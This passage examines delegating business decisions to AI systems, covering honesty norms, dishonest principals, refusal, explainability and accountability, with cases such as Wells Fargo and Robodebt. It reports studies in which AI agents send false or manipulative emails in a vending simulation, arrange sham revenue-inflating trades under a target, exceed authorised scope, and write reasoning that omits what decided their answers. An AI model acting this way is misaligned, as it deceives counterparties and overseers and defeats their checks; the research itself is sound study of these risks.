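When Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote about the vase in 2019, a typical AI agent learned what to do almost entirely from its reward. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including laws, complaints, apologies and advice columns, and developers then train them further on human ratings or written principles. A current model has already learned that people dislike broken vases. It is still unclear whether it will act on such knowledge when it is running a business and has to meet a target.

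The norms may also be less firmly fixed than they seem. Hadfield and Koh cite a model that researchers had trained further to write code with security holes. After that training, the model suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin, which it had not done before. A buyer who adapts a model to a narrow task could in principle disrupt its behavior on other tasks without noticing.

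In Project Vend, first described in 2025, Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small self-service shop in its San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message. The first version lost money. Staff talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes below cost. Newer models did better, but one was ready to agree a future price for onions, which American law has prohibited since 1958, and offered somebody a security job below California's minimum wage. Claude made these mistakes because it had absorbed a norm of helping whoever was talking to it and lacked a shopkeeper's sense of when to say no, not because it was optimising ruthlessly.

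In the simulation Vending-Bench Arena, several AI agents each run a competing vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year, and they can email one another. They are told to run the business profitably, with no instruction for or against lying. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) classified 2,583 of these emails from 20 simulations with 13 models. It counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. It found that 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, and every simulation had some. The rate for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% and was unrelated to how much a model earned when running a business alone.

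About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, and many of these may have been mistakes. Li and colleagues looked for intent in summaries of the models' reasoning, which were available for 218 flagged emails. They found it clearly stated in 33, but their main classifier found no intent behind any of the false claims. However, the summaries may omit some reasoning, and for another 69 emails that had seemed innocent, the reasoning showed that the sender was knowingly misleading the recipient.

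The agents were very careless in what they said about payments. They made 137 false claims, all of which they could have checked against their bank records, and in 73% of these cases they had looked at the records within the previous simulated day. An honest trader makes sure before saying "I have paid you", but the agents rarely did. They were also more likely to send a misaligned email back if they had recently received one from a rival (1.65 times the odds).

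The exact rate is uncertain. A language model classified the emails, and one researcher checked its labels on only 50 of them. The model agreed with the researcher on 92% of those 50 but missed over 40% of the ones the researcher considered misaligned. Classifiers built on two other companies' models gave similar overall rates, of 10.4% and 11.5%. Nobody has put human shopkeepers through the same simulated year, which is a more serious gap for comparing AI and human delegates. Human traders lie to one another too, and without their rate we can't tell whether 12.6% is high.

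*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a machine version of the Wells Fargo case. Six AI agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers, and trade with one another. Sugiura and colleagues saw no misconduct when the agents were told only to maximise profit. They then told both roasters that the board had set a revenue target of $20,000 for the month and would replace them if they missed it. The roasters were also told that profit would not count in their evaluation and that they could choose how to meet the target. No model had reached that much revenue without a target.

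GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, responded by proposing a sham exchange. Each roaster would sell the other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Neither would be better off, but each could record $30,000 of revenue. When Astra ran both roasters, they made such trades in all three runs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro also accepted Astra's proposal in all three runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted in two. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target and faced the same threat of replacement, but it never accepted. It replied that the trade had "no real economic substance" and that it wouldn't take part whatever the target.

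Sugiura and colleagues also tried replacing the revenue target with a profit target. The roasters could inflate profit in the same way, because each counted the overpriced coffee it had bought as a valuable asset. These trades became rare when the researchers changed the accounting rules so that unsold stock lost its inflated value at the end of the month. The two Astra agents then turned to a subtler scheme. They withheld good coffee from the retailers, which kept the official market price high, and sold it to each other at the highest price the new rule allowed.

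Adding one sentence, either a warning of an audit or a ban on fraud, was more effective and stopped the inflated trades. The model could evidently recognise and follow the norm, but under pressure it didn't do so until somebody mentioned it. The agents still chased revenue by legal means that the owner of a roasting company would not want, such as selling coffee for less than it cost them. With three runs for each combination of models, the results show that such behaviour occurs but are weak evidence of how common it would be.

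The norm of staying within one's authority matters more than any of these, because every other limit in the instructions depends on it. An employee asked to book a hotel doesn't log into the boss's bank account to pay for it. Reuters reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in the company's own tests. One of the most capable systems in existence therefore sometimes broke a norm that employers rarely think to write down. However, OpenAI found this out before release, and few employers can test a recruit so thoroughly.

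Language models have thus weakened, but not refuted, the claim that machines lack norms by default. They have learned the norms and often follow them, but how reliably they do so varies between models and with the pressure in the instructions. A principal should therefore write down the limits that an employee would take for granted, then test whether the chosen model stays within them when the target is hard to reach.

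### When the principal wants something dishonest

The principals discussed so far had honest aims but expressed them badly. Others want the delegate to cheat, and they may find it easier to ask a machine than a person.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants reported die rolls and could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they rolled. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When participants had a machine report for them, their honesty depended on how they instructed it. Among those who had to write explicit rules stating which number to report for each roll, about three-quarters were honest. Among those who only set the machine a goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, between 12% and 16% chose full honesty.

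Writing a rule requires people to state the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one, whereas they can move a setting towards profit without mentioning lying. Selecting examples for the machine to learn from also led to more cheating than writing explicit rules did. The effects appeared whether delegation was required or optional.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either another person or a language model. They didn't consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked people, but the delegates' responses differed much more. When told to cheat as much as possible, human delegates complied roughly 25 to 40% of the time and language models roughly 60 to 95%, depending on the task and the model. Telling the models not to cheat reduced their compliance, especially when the warning named the specific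 act, but usually didn't eliminate it. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The finding about goal-setting isn't out of date for that reason, because it concerns how people behave.

When people would rather not make a decision, they also seem more willing to hand it to a machine than to another person. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments with 5,639 participants in total. Participants could choose between a $5 donation that would provide a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation that would provide vitamin A supplements for seven children, or they could delegate the choice and never learn the result. In the first experiment, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI system and 6.75% when it was another participant. In the second, which used broader samples from Germany and the United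 States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

Hüholt and Szech think that people used the AI system to escape responsibility and justified this by persuading themselves that it was competent. When the donation was real rather than hypothetical, participants delegated to the AI system more often and to a person less often. They also rated the system's moral ability slightly higher, at 2.81 on a five-point scale compared with 2.63. Among people who delegated to the AI system in the first experiment, 44% said it would make a better decision, and only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Hüholt and Szech regard the first reason as partly self-serving, but some participants may have meant it.

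Neither donation was dishonest, so the experiments show only that people are more willing to pass a difficult moral choice to a machine. In both experiments, most participants still decided for themselves. The result of the goal-setting experiment is more worrying for delegated business decisions, because businesses already give instructions as goals. A manager may leave honesty out of an instruction to maximise profit by accident or because it is convenient, and the instruction looks the same either way.

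### Refusal as a safeguard

A dishonest manager who can't do everything alone has to involve other people, and any of them may refuse, resign or tell somebody. The argument is that machines remove this safeguard, which exists without any law, because a program has no conscience and does what its owner wants. The results of Köbis and colleagues seem to support this, since their human delegates refused most requests to cheat fully, while the machines refused few.

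But the people in that experiment had no boss, and their rent didn't depend on their answer. Staff at Wells Fargo faced both pressures, and thousands of them complied. In Stanley Milgram's experiment of 1963, 26 of 40 participants gave another person what they believed to be a dangerous electric shock because a man in a laboratory coat told them to continue. Employers can also choose whom to ask. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals selected delegates to divide money between the principal and a stranger. The delegates competed for the work, and those who would have been generous tended not to be hired, so strangers ended up with less than when principals divided the money themselves.

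The protection that refusal gives therefore depends on how many people the scheme needs. Suppose each of three employees would comply with a dishonest order 40% of the time, independently of the others. If the scheme needs all three, it succeeds about 6% of the time (0.4³). If it needs only one, it succeeds about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). Suppose the manager then replaces all three with copies of a model that complies with 80% of such orders, and that the copies always respond alike. The scheme now succeeds 80% of the time in both cases. The replacement removes a strong safeguard if the scheme needed everyone's help, but it changes little if one willing person was enough, as at Wells Fargo, where a single employee could open a false account.

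Real employees don't decide independently of one another, since people who see colleagues going along with something tend to do the same. But they can make the matter public, which a model's refusal doesn't do by itself. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the pressure in Wells Fargo's branches in 2013, largely from the accounts of current and former staff, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in 2015. Refusal had failed inside the bank, and the staff who talked to the newspaper were a better safeguard, though a slow one.

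Models also refuse. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected every sham trade in *CoffeeBench*, and because a trade needs two parties, its refusal stopped Astra's scheme in all nine runs that paired them under a target. Its developer decided how it should respond, so an employer can't remove the refusal by threatening its livelihood or wearing it down over several years. But the employer can rephrase the order or switch to a more compliant model, and either costs far less than replacing a workforce.

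The safeguard remains when a machine takes over, but it moves from the employees to whoever trains and chooses the model. This makes it easier to inspect, because an auditor can give a model a thousand dishonest orders in an afternoon and count how many it carries out, which nobody could do with a prospective employee. The audit should also include targets that can't be met honestly, with no mention of cheating, because a model that refuses every openly dishonest order may still arrange a sham sale when given only a revenue target.

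## Getting reasons for a decision and testing them

Counting how often a model obeys dishonest orders measures its behavior but doesn't explain its decisions. A rejected applicant wants to know the reasons, and so does the employer, who can't otherwise tell a sound rejection from a mistake. A decision is opaque when the people affected by it, or the people in charge, can't find out the reasons for it. Personnel departments and welfare offices had this problem long before they used software.

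### Where opacity comes from

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) gives three reasons an algorithm can be opaque. A company or government may keep the algorithm's workings secret, the people affected may lack the technical training to understand them, or a machine-learning model may combine its inputs in ways too complex for anyone to follow.

Firms and agencies have always had the first two problems. An employer rarely shows a rejected applicant the interviewer's notes, and a benefits rulebook may be public but too hard for a claimant to use without an adviser. They have the third only in part. Nobody can trace how a supervisor's brain produced a hunch, but the hunch is usually about something colleagues have a word for, such as confidence or punctuality, while a model may rely on a combination of 500 fields that has no name.

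The legal scholar Cofone (2026) argues in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* that secrecy matters most in practice. His main example is nH Predict, a program that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after an illness. Managers set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the forecast. A Senate investigation found that the insurer's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after the program came into use. According to a lawsuit, patients won about nine in ten of their appeals, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals may have been lower, but such a high success rate should have prompted somebody to check.

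UnitedHealth had these numbers all along, and anyone could have read them without understanding the model. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered the company to produce policies, training materials and documents on its internal AI review board. Managers gave staff the 1% target, and an insurer with no software could have kept a similar target just as secret.

Companies often defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a system they understood. Cofone replies that gaming is a danger only if applicants can easily meet a criterion without becoming better candidates. For example, somebody who pays every bill on time for years to raise a credit score has become a better borrower.

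### Whether machines should face a stricter test

If people's decisions are opaque too, it may seem unfair to ask more of a machine. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that it usually is. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning as two premises:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
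2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.

People often construct their reasons after deciding, which supports the first premise. A loan officer may warm to a well-dressed applicant within seconds and then cite the applicant's income. In one experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and they explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Software can already produce the everyday kind of reasons that people give. For example, an insurer's program can show a driver that night trips raised the premium, and that a driver who made at most 10% of trips at night would have paid the lowest rate.

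Committee members have to justify themselves to one another, but Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this improves their reasons much. They cite a 1978 study in which people were more likely to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if the stranger gave an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") than if the stranger gave none. The empty reason helped only when the favour was small, and made no difference when the stranger wanted 20 copies.

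The second premise rests on what explanations are for. A judge's everyday reasons are enough for deciding whether to accept a judgment or appeal, so nobody asks for a scan of the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues think the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a human or a machine decides. They were objecting to proposals like one from a House of Lords committee in 2018, which wanted to hold back any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life until it could fully explain its decisions. A possible explanation for such demands comes from the psychologists Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people ask more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide, according to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society.

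Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes the first premise because giving a reason partly commits a person to acting on it. A recruiter who tells colleagues that she rejected someone for lack of experience will face criticism if she hires an equally inexperienced person the next day. She therefore tends to apply that reason from then on, even if it wasn't why she rejected the first candidate. When researchers showed people the same two photographs again, those who had been fooled tended to pick the face they had defended by mistake. A program that explains a model's decisions has no such effect, because it describes the model without changing it. If a model relies on ethnicity and the program attributes its forecasts to age, which is correlated with ethnicity, the error continues until a programmer finds it.

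This shows that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, which is all that Peters claims. But the recruiter's commitment helps future applicants more than the one she has already rejected, who still doesn't learn the real reason for the rejection. The commitment also depends on somebody noticing when she is inconsistent, and a supervisor who tells nobody her reasons hasn't made one.

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh offer two arguments for a stricter test. One starts from the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people in 2018. A control program pushed the Boeing 737 Max's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The useful explanation is that the design relied on a single sensor. We could also say that the program "believed" the nose was too high, but that wouldn't help anyone prevent the next crash. Engineers can inspect and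 change a program's design far more easily than a pilot's brain, and they are more responsible for it. This argument defeats the second premise, since matching human transparency isn't enough when we could get more from the machine with reasonable effort.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also dispute the first premise. Some models use quantities that match no human concept, such as one pixel's colour value raised to the seventh power and divided by the cube of another's. A separate program can give an approximate reason in plain words, but nobody can check that it accurately describes how the model works. The argument is strong for image recognition but weaker for a hiring model with 20 inputs that any applicant would understand, such as the length of their last job.

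Hill does not dispute the first premise but rejects the second. He argues that we can tolerate human opacity because people's hidden processes are fairly stable, similar from person to person and reasonably safe. AI systems vary widely, change quickly and may go wrong in new ways, for instance by discriminating on grounds that no prejudiced manager would think of and that are harder to detect. The insurance underwriters' premiums typically differed by 55%, which suggests that Hill overstates how alike people are, though insurers at least know to look for that kind of error. His argument also applies less to some systems, such as a scorecard that a bank has used for ten years and knows better than it knows most of its loan officers.

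The first premise is therefore true of some systems but not others, and the second is false in general. Even a model no more opaque than a manager may make unfamiliar errors, and it is much easier to test. These are reasons to test models more strictly, but not to reject every model that nobody can fully explain, because the alternative may be a manager who makes worse decisions and can't be fully explained either.

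### Rerunning a decision on altered applications

If the call-centre company wants to know whether its screening model treats applicants with distinctively Black names worse, it can give the model two copies of each real application that differ only in the name. It couldn't test a manager this way, because the manager would recognise the second copy.

To work out how many pairs it needs, the company can score each pair 1 if only the copy with the white name passes, −1 if only the copy with the Black name passes, and 0 if both copies get the same result. The average score, d, is the gap in pass rates. Squaring the scores turns every −1 into 1, so the average squared score, s, is the share of pairs in which the two copies get different results. The variance of the scores is s − d², and with n pairs the standard error of the gap is √((s − d²)/n).

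By convention, an auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For this, the gap has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Solving for n gives

n = 7.84 × (s − d²) / d²

The average racial gap among the large American employers that Kline and colleagues tested was 2.1 percentage points. If the model gives different results for 5% of pairs, detecting a gap of that size takes

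7.84 × (0.05 − 0.021²) / 0.021² ≈ 880 pairs

or 1,760 runs of the model. If the company instead compared two separate groups of applicants, of whom about 24% passed, it would need about 6,500 people in each group, because ordinary differences between applicants would obscure the effect of the name. Noise in the model makes the audit larger. If 20% of pairs get different results, the company needs about 3,550 pairs, though a computer can still process them quickly.

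The company can test a stated reason in the same way. Suppose an explanation program attributes 200 rejections to a short work history. The company can lengthen the work history in all 200 applications and rerun the model. If only ten applicants now pass, the explanation was wrong or badly incomplete. Some applicants may have failed on two grounds, either of which was enough for rejection, so the company should also try changing two details at once. It should avoid impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years' experience, because the model's output for them may reveal little about how it handles real applicants.

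Swapping names doesn't detect indirect discrimination. A model that ignores names but marks applicants down for gaps in their work history may reject more women, who more often take time out to care for children. To detect this, the company has to compare the pass rates of real men and women, then check whether gaps in work history predict how well someone does the job.

These tests also require access to the model. The vendor can rerun it as often as it likes, and the employer can if the contract allows it, but a rejected applicant usually can't. A vendor with real trade secrets can still let an independent auditor examine the model under a confidentiality agreement, as Cofone suggests, and publish only summary figures.

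An audit covers only the version of the model that the auditor tested. An update can affect every decision at once, whereas an employer seldom replaces all its staff at the same time. If the vendor updates the model, the employer should run the test again, with some new applications in case the vendor has adjusted the model to suit the old ones.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but experiments with altered inputs show that this reasoning can omit whatever decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint was almost certainly the reason, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet's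 reasoning mentioned it in only 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found a similar problem in hiring. In a simple test, telling the models not to discriminate removed the bias. But when the researchers added details about the company and told the models to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Swapping the applicants' names revealed this bias, but the models' written reasoning showed no sign of it.

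Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. Written reasoning is still worth reading, since in the vending-machine simulations it showed that some innocent-looking emails were deliberately deceptive. A passage that reveals misconduct is good evidence of it, but finding no such passage does little to show that the model behaved well, especially as developers often show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

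The people in the photograph experiment were no better at reporting what had determined their choices. But an employer can plant hints in a thousand applications and measure how often its own model fails to mention them, whereas a manager given the same test would soon notice.

### Simple models or explanations of complex ones

Since explanations can be wrong, an employer or regulator might prefer to allow only models simple enough to read in full. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, work out when this is worth the loss of accuracy. They consider a principal, such as a regulator, that lets a delegate with different aims, such as a lender, build a scoring model. The principal can restrict the delegate to a few variables and so have full control. Or it can allow a complex model and look only at a simple summary of how the scores vary with a few chosen variables.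 The principal then decides what the summary must look like, and the delegate controls everything the summary leaves out.

If the two would give the same person different scores, the complex model serves the principal better exactly when

disagreement the summary misses < accuracy the simple model loses

Both sides are mean squared errors. The left side measures the part of the difference between the delegate's and the principal's preferred scores that the summary's variables can't capture. The right side measures the part of the principal's preferred score that the simple model's variables can't capture.

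Suppose half of the call centre's applicants have a gap in their work history, and gaps are unrelated to experience. The company thinks a gap should lower an applicant's score by 2 points, but the hiring manager would build a model that lowers it by 6. They agree about everything else. A penalty of k points that applies to half of the applicants has a variance of k²/4. A simple model that uses only experience leaves out the 2-point penalty, so its error is 2²/4 = 1. If the company allows a complex model and checks only how it treats experience, the penalty for gaps will be 4 points too high, for an error of 4²/4 = 4. The simple model has the smaller error, so the company should insist on it.

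If the manager wanted a penalty of only 3 points, the error would be 1²/4 = 0.25 and the complex model would be better. The company could do better still by checking how the model treats gaps instead of experience, because it could then set the penalty at 2 points and lose nothing. Blattner and colleagues prove that, in general, the best summary covers whatever the principal and the delegate disagree about, even if other variables describe the model better overall. When the concern is discrimination, those are the variables that best predict which group a person belongs to.

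The test used about 300,000 American credit files and a scoring model built from more than 500 variables. With no restrictions, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than ethnic minority applicants. A general-purpose summary of the model let the regulator reduce the gap to 0.9 points, and a summary aimed at group differences reduced it almost to zero. Restricting the lender to a simple model narrowed the gap by only 1 point and made its forecasts considerably worse.

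The files were real, but the lender and the regulator were simulated. A targeted summary also reveals only the disagreements that a principal already suspects, so it gives little protection against the unfamiliar errors that worry Hill. There is no case for a complex model if a simple one predicts equally well. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose view Peters discusses, argues that simple models need not be less accurate, and a lender can check this by building both kinds and comparing their predictions.

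### What the law requires

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must state its main reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to be factors that the lender actually used, whether a scoring system or a loan officer made the decision. A lender therefore breaks the rule if it gives a plausible reason that played no part in the decision, and the regulation makes no exception for models that are hard to explain. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how long would have been enough.

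The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer's credit as too poor. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. A formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this duty, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might. A company can find that out by rerunning the assessment on altered data. The court also held that a company that claims a trade secret can't simply refuse to explain,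 but must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The court preferred an understandable explanation to a technical one, which is close to what Zerilli and colleagues recommend. The two legal systems differ on whether machines should face a stricter test. The American rule covers refusals by loan officers as well as by computers. The European right to an explanation, like the right to human review, applies only to automated decisions, so a shop assistant who refused the same customer on a hunch would not have had to explain the refusal under that rule.

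## Settling who answers when a decision does harm

Even a truthful explanation of a bad decision doesn't settle who has to do something about it. If a call-centre supervisor turns down good applicants out of prejudice, the company can dismiss the supervisor and a court can make the company pay. If a model turns them down, people often complain that nobody is accountable. Whether they are right depends on which of at least three things they mean by "accountable".

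### Blame, compensation and explanation

Someone deserves blame for a harm if they did wrong and have no good excuse. Someone owes compensation if the law or a contract makes them pay for the harm, even if they were not at fault. Someone has to explain what happened and change or stop what they are doing if a court, a regulator or a superior can order them to.

These burdens often fall on different people. When a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the driver deserves the blame, but the employer usually pays, because the law makes employers liable for wrongs that staff commit in the course of their work (vicarious liability). If tired drivers keep having accidents, the manager who plans their shifts has to explain why and change the rota.

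A scoring model has no money to pay compensation, and hardly anyone thinks that today's models can deserve blame. A language model can write an apology, but the company has to reopen the rejected applications. People or organisations must therefore take on all three burdens when the delegate is a machine. Philosophers have argued mostly about blame, although a rejected applicant may care more about getting compensation and having the decision reviewed.

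### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would do harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns can't predict its behaviour, even in principle, and so can't fully control it.
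3. They are therefore not responsible for what it does, and neither is the machine.

Matthias thought giving up such machines was unrealistic, so he expected society to face a "responsibility gap". List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, takes a more precise definition from Johannes Himmelreich. A gap exists when something that can't itself be responsible does harm, nobody else is fully responsible, and a normal person who had done the same thing would have been. The last condition distinguishes gaps from bad luck. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, illustrates bad luck with a freak stampede in a town centre that injures people although the pedestrians, the police and the council all behaved properly.

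Premise 2 rests on a confusion between predicting each decision and foreseeing a kind of harm. The call-centre company can't predict which good applicants its model will reject, but it knows the model will reject some. It could also run the model on 880 pairs of altered applications to find out whether Black applicants fare worse. The owner of a bad-tempered dog can't predict whom it will bite either, and we don't accept that as an excuse. List believes gaps are possible but agrees that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse manufacturers and operators.

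Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that if everyone took proper care, nobody deserves blame for the harm. They hold that anyone who didn't is indirectly to blame, for designing, building or regulating the machine badly. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that we hold one another responsible in several ways, and that some of these remain possible when a machine makes the decision.

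These replies leave one difference between human and machine delegates. Suppose a recruiter secretly throws away applications from women, although the company chose, trained and supervised him with proper care. The recruiter is to blame, and the company has an excuse. Now suppose the delegate is a model that rejects the same women because of a fault no reasonable test would have found. The women lose just as much, but nobody is to blame. List would call this a gap, while Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call it a blameless harm, so they disagree more about how to describe the case than about the facts. With either delegate, a court could still order the company to compensate the women, and a regulator could still make it explain what happened and stop the practice.

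### Many hands

Organisations could lose track of who was to blame long before they had software. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials make small contributions to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official's own contribution, because blaming whoever is at the top punishes people for things they couldn't have known about, and blaming everybody treats a clerk who objected the same as a minister who insisted. He was also strict about excuses, and held officials responsible for signing an order even if somebody else would have signed it anyway.

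In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to software, which teams write in pieces and firms assemble from other firms' products. Her examples include the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. The causes included programming errors, poor testing and a manufacturer that was slow to believe reports of accidents. Nissenbaum described three further obstacles to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them. She also warned against confusing accountability with compensation, since a company may pay its victims without anyone answering for the harm.

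Using a predictive model can add to the people responsible for a decision, such as those who collected the training data. But it can also reduce their number. If 40 supervisors each reject a few applicants unfairly, they share the blame, and most of them will never find out what they did. When a model makes the same unfair rejections, the company can at least name the one manager who approved it.

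### Corporations as a precedent

The law has already dealt with one kind of delegate that isn't a person, the company. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody was held legally responsible in proportion to the disaster, because the law required a guilty individual and did not treat the company as one. In 2007 the United Kingdom made it possible to convict an organisation of manslaughter for how its senior management ran it.

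List thinks AI systems pose the same problem as corporations and may allow the same solution. Both corporations and advanced AI systems are non-human and act on something like beliefs and goals. He considers an entity fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgments and act on them, has the information it needs to do so, and controls its choices. Some corporations qualify, in his view, because they have compliance departments and ethics committees, and because outsiders can argue with them and sometimes change their positions. He sees no reason in principle why a machine could not qualify too, though he thought in 2021 that existing systems might not.

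He therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is itself fit to be held responsible or if its legal representatives take over full responsibility, with assets or insurance to pay for any harm. Otherwise a company could avoid responsibility for a risky decision by handing it to a program. Responsibility would have to pass to somebody with money and authority, not, for example, to a junior reviewer who clicked "approve".

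*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's paper, disputes both halves of the condition. It argues that nobody knows how to build a machine with moral judgment, and that a ban on machines without it could keep out a medical system that makes fewer mistakes than doctors. It also argues that making someone else liable would be unfair, because a responsibility gap arises only when nobody is fully responsible. Company directors at least agreed to their role, but nobody has agreed to answer for an AI system that changes after it leaves the developer. If the developer pays anyway, that is ordinary corporate liability, and AI needs no rule of its own. A no-fault insurance scheme could compensate patients without holding anybody liable.

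The fairness objection is much weaker once we separate compensation from blame. Food producers in many countries must pay for harm from contaminated products even when they took every precaution, and these payments don't imply that they did anything wrong. A lender that profits from a scoring model can likewise treat payments for the model's mistakes as a cost of using it. No-fault insurance would compensate victims equally well, but it would give the lender less reason to test the model unless premiums rose with the number of claims. The comment's point that corporate law already covers most cases is more convincing, because a company or agency is behind nearly every model used for hiring, lending or benefits.

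In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) dispute the comparison between corporations and AI. They call the idea of a shortfall in responsibility confused, because a bad event doesn't create a fixed amount of blame that somebody must receive. They also argue that people can't escape blame by hiding behind a corporation, because those who set up an organisation to do harm without being blamed are responsible for setting it up.

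Their main point is that corporations consist of people and act through them, while AI systems do neither. Punishing a corporation gives its shareholders a reason to watch the managers more closely, but a model contains no people who could respond in this way. They imagine a racist programmer who builds a system for approving mortgages and later abandons his prejudices. The system would keep making decisions as before, whereas if every member of a racist organisation had the same change of heart, they would start to remove its racist policies.

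This shows that a model can't inherit responsibility from people inside it. It doesn't support Bhargava and Velasquez's further suggestion that no people are involved, which they make by saying that humans don't operate AI agents in any meaningful sense. A bank chooses every day whether to keep using its mortgage system, and after the first credible complaint it is responsible for that choice. In his framework, List also holds people responsible to the extent that they operated, authorised or designed the system.

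### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of an automated economic decision that went wrong, and its software was entirely predictable. Jones reports in *Fearful and forceless* that the scheme unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The program took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. Their annual income was $26,000, so the program would assume they earned $1,000 every fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the program would calculate an overpayment of 13 × $500 = $6,500, although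 the person owed nothing.

Before 2015, staff checked such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for the missing details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. The program contained no AI and did what officials had designed it to do, so Matthias's argument doesn't apply to it. Anyone who worked through one such case by hand could have found the mistake.

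Some officials knew that the scheme had a legal problem. In 2014, advice within the Department of Social Services warned that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The Department of Human Services, which would run the scheme, was then preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) later investigated six people. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they worked on the Cabinet submission. ACS's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that he knew of the 2014 advice. The commission also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017.

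The government cancelled or refunded the debts and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in a class action in 2020 and another A$475 million in 2025. Ministers and officials also had to answer questions in public before a royal commission, which reported in 2023.

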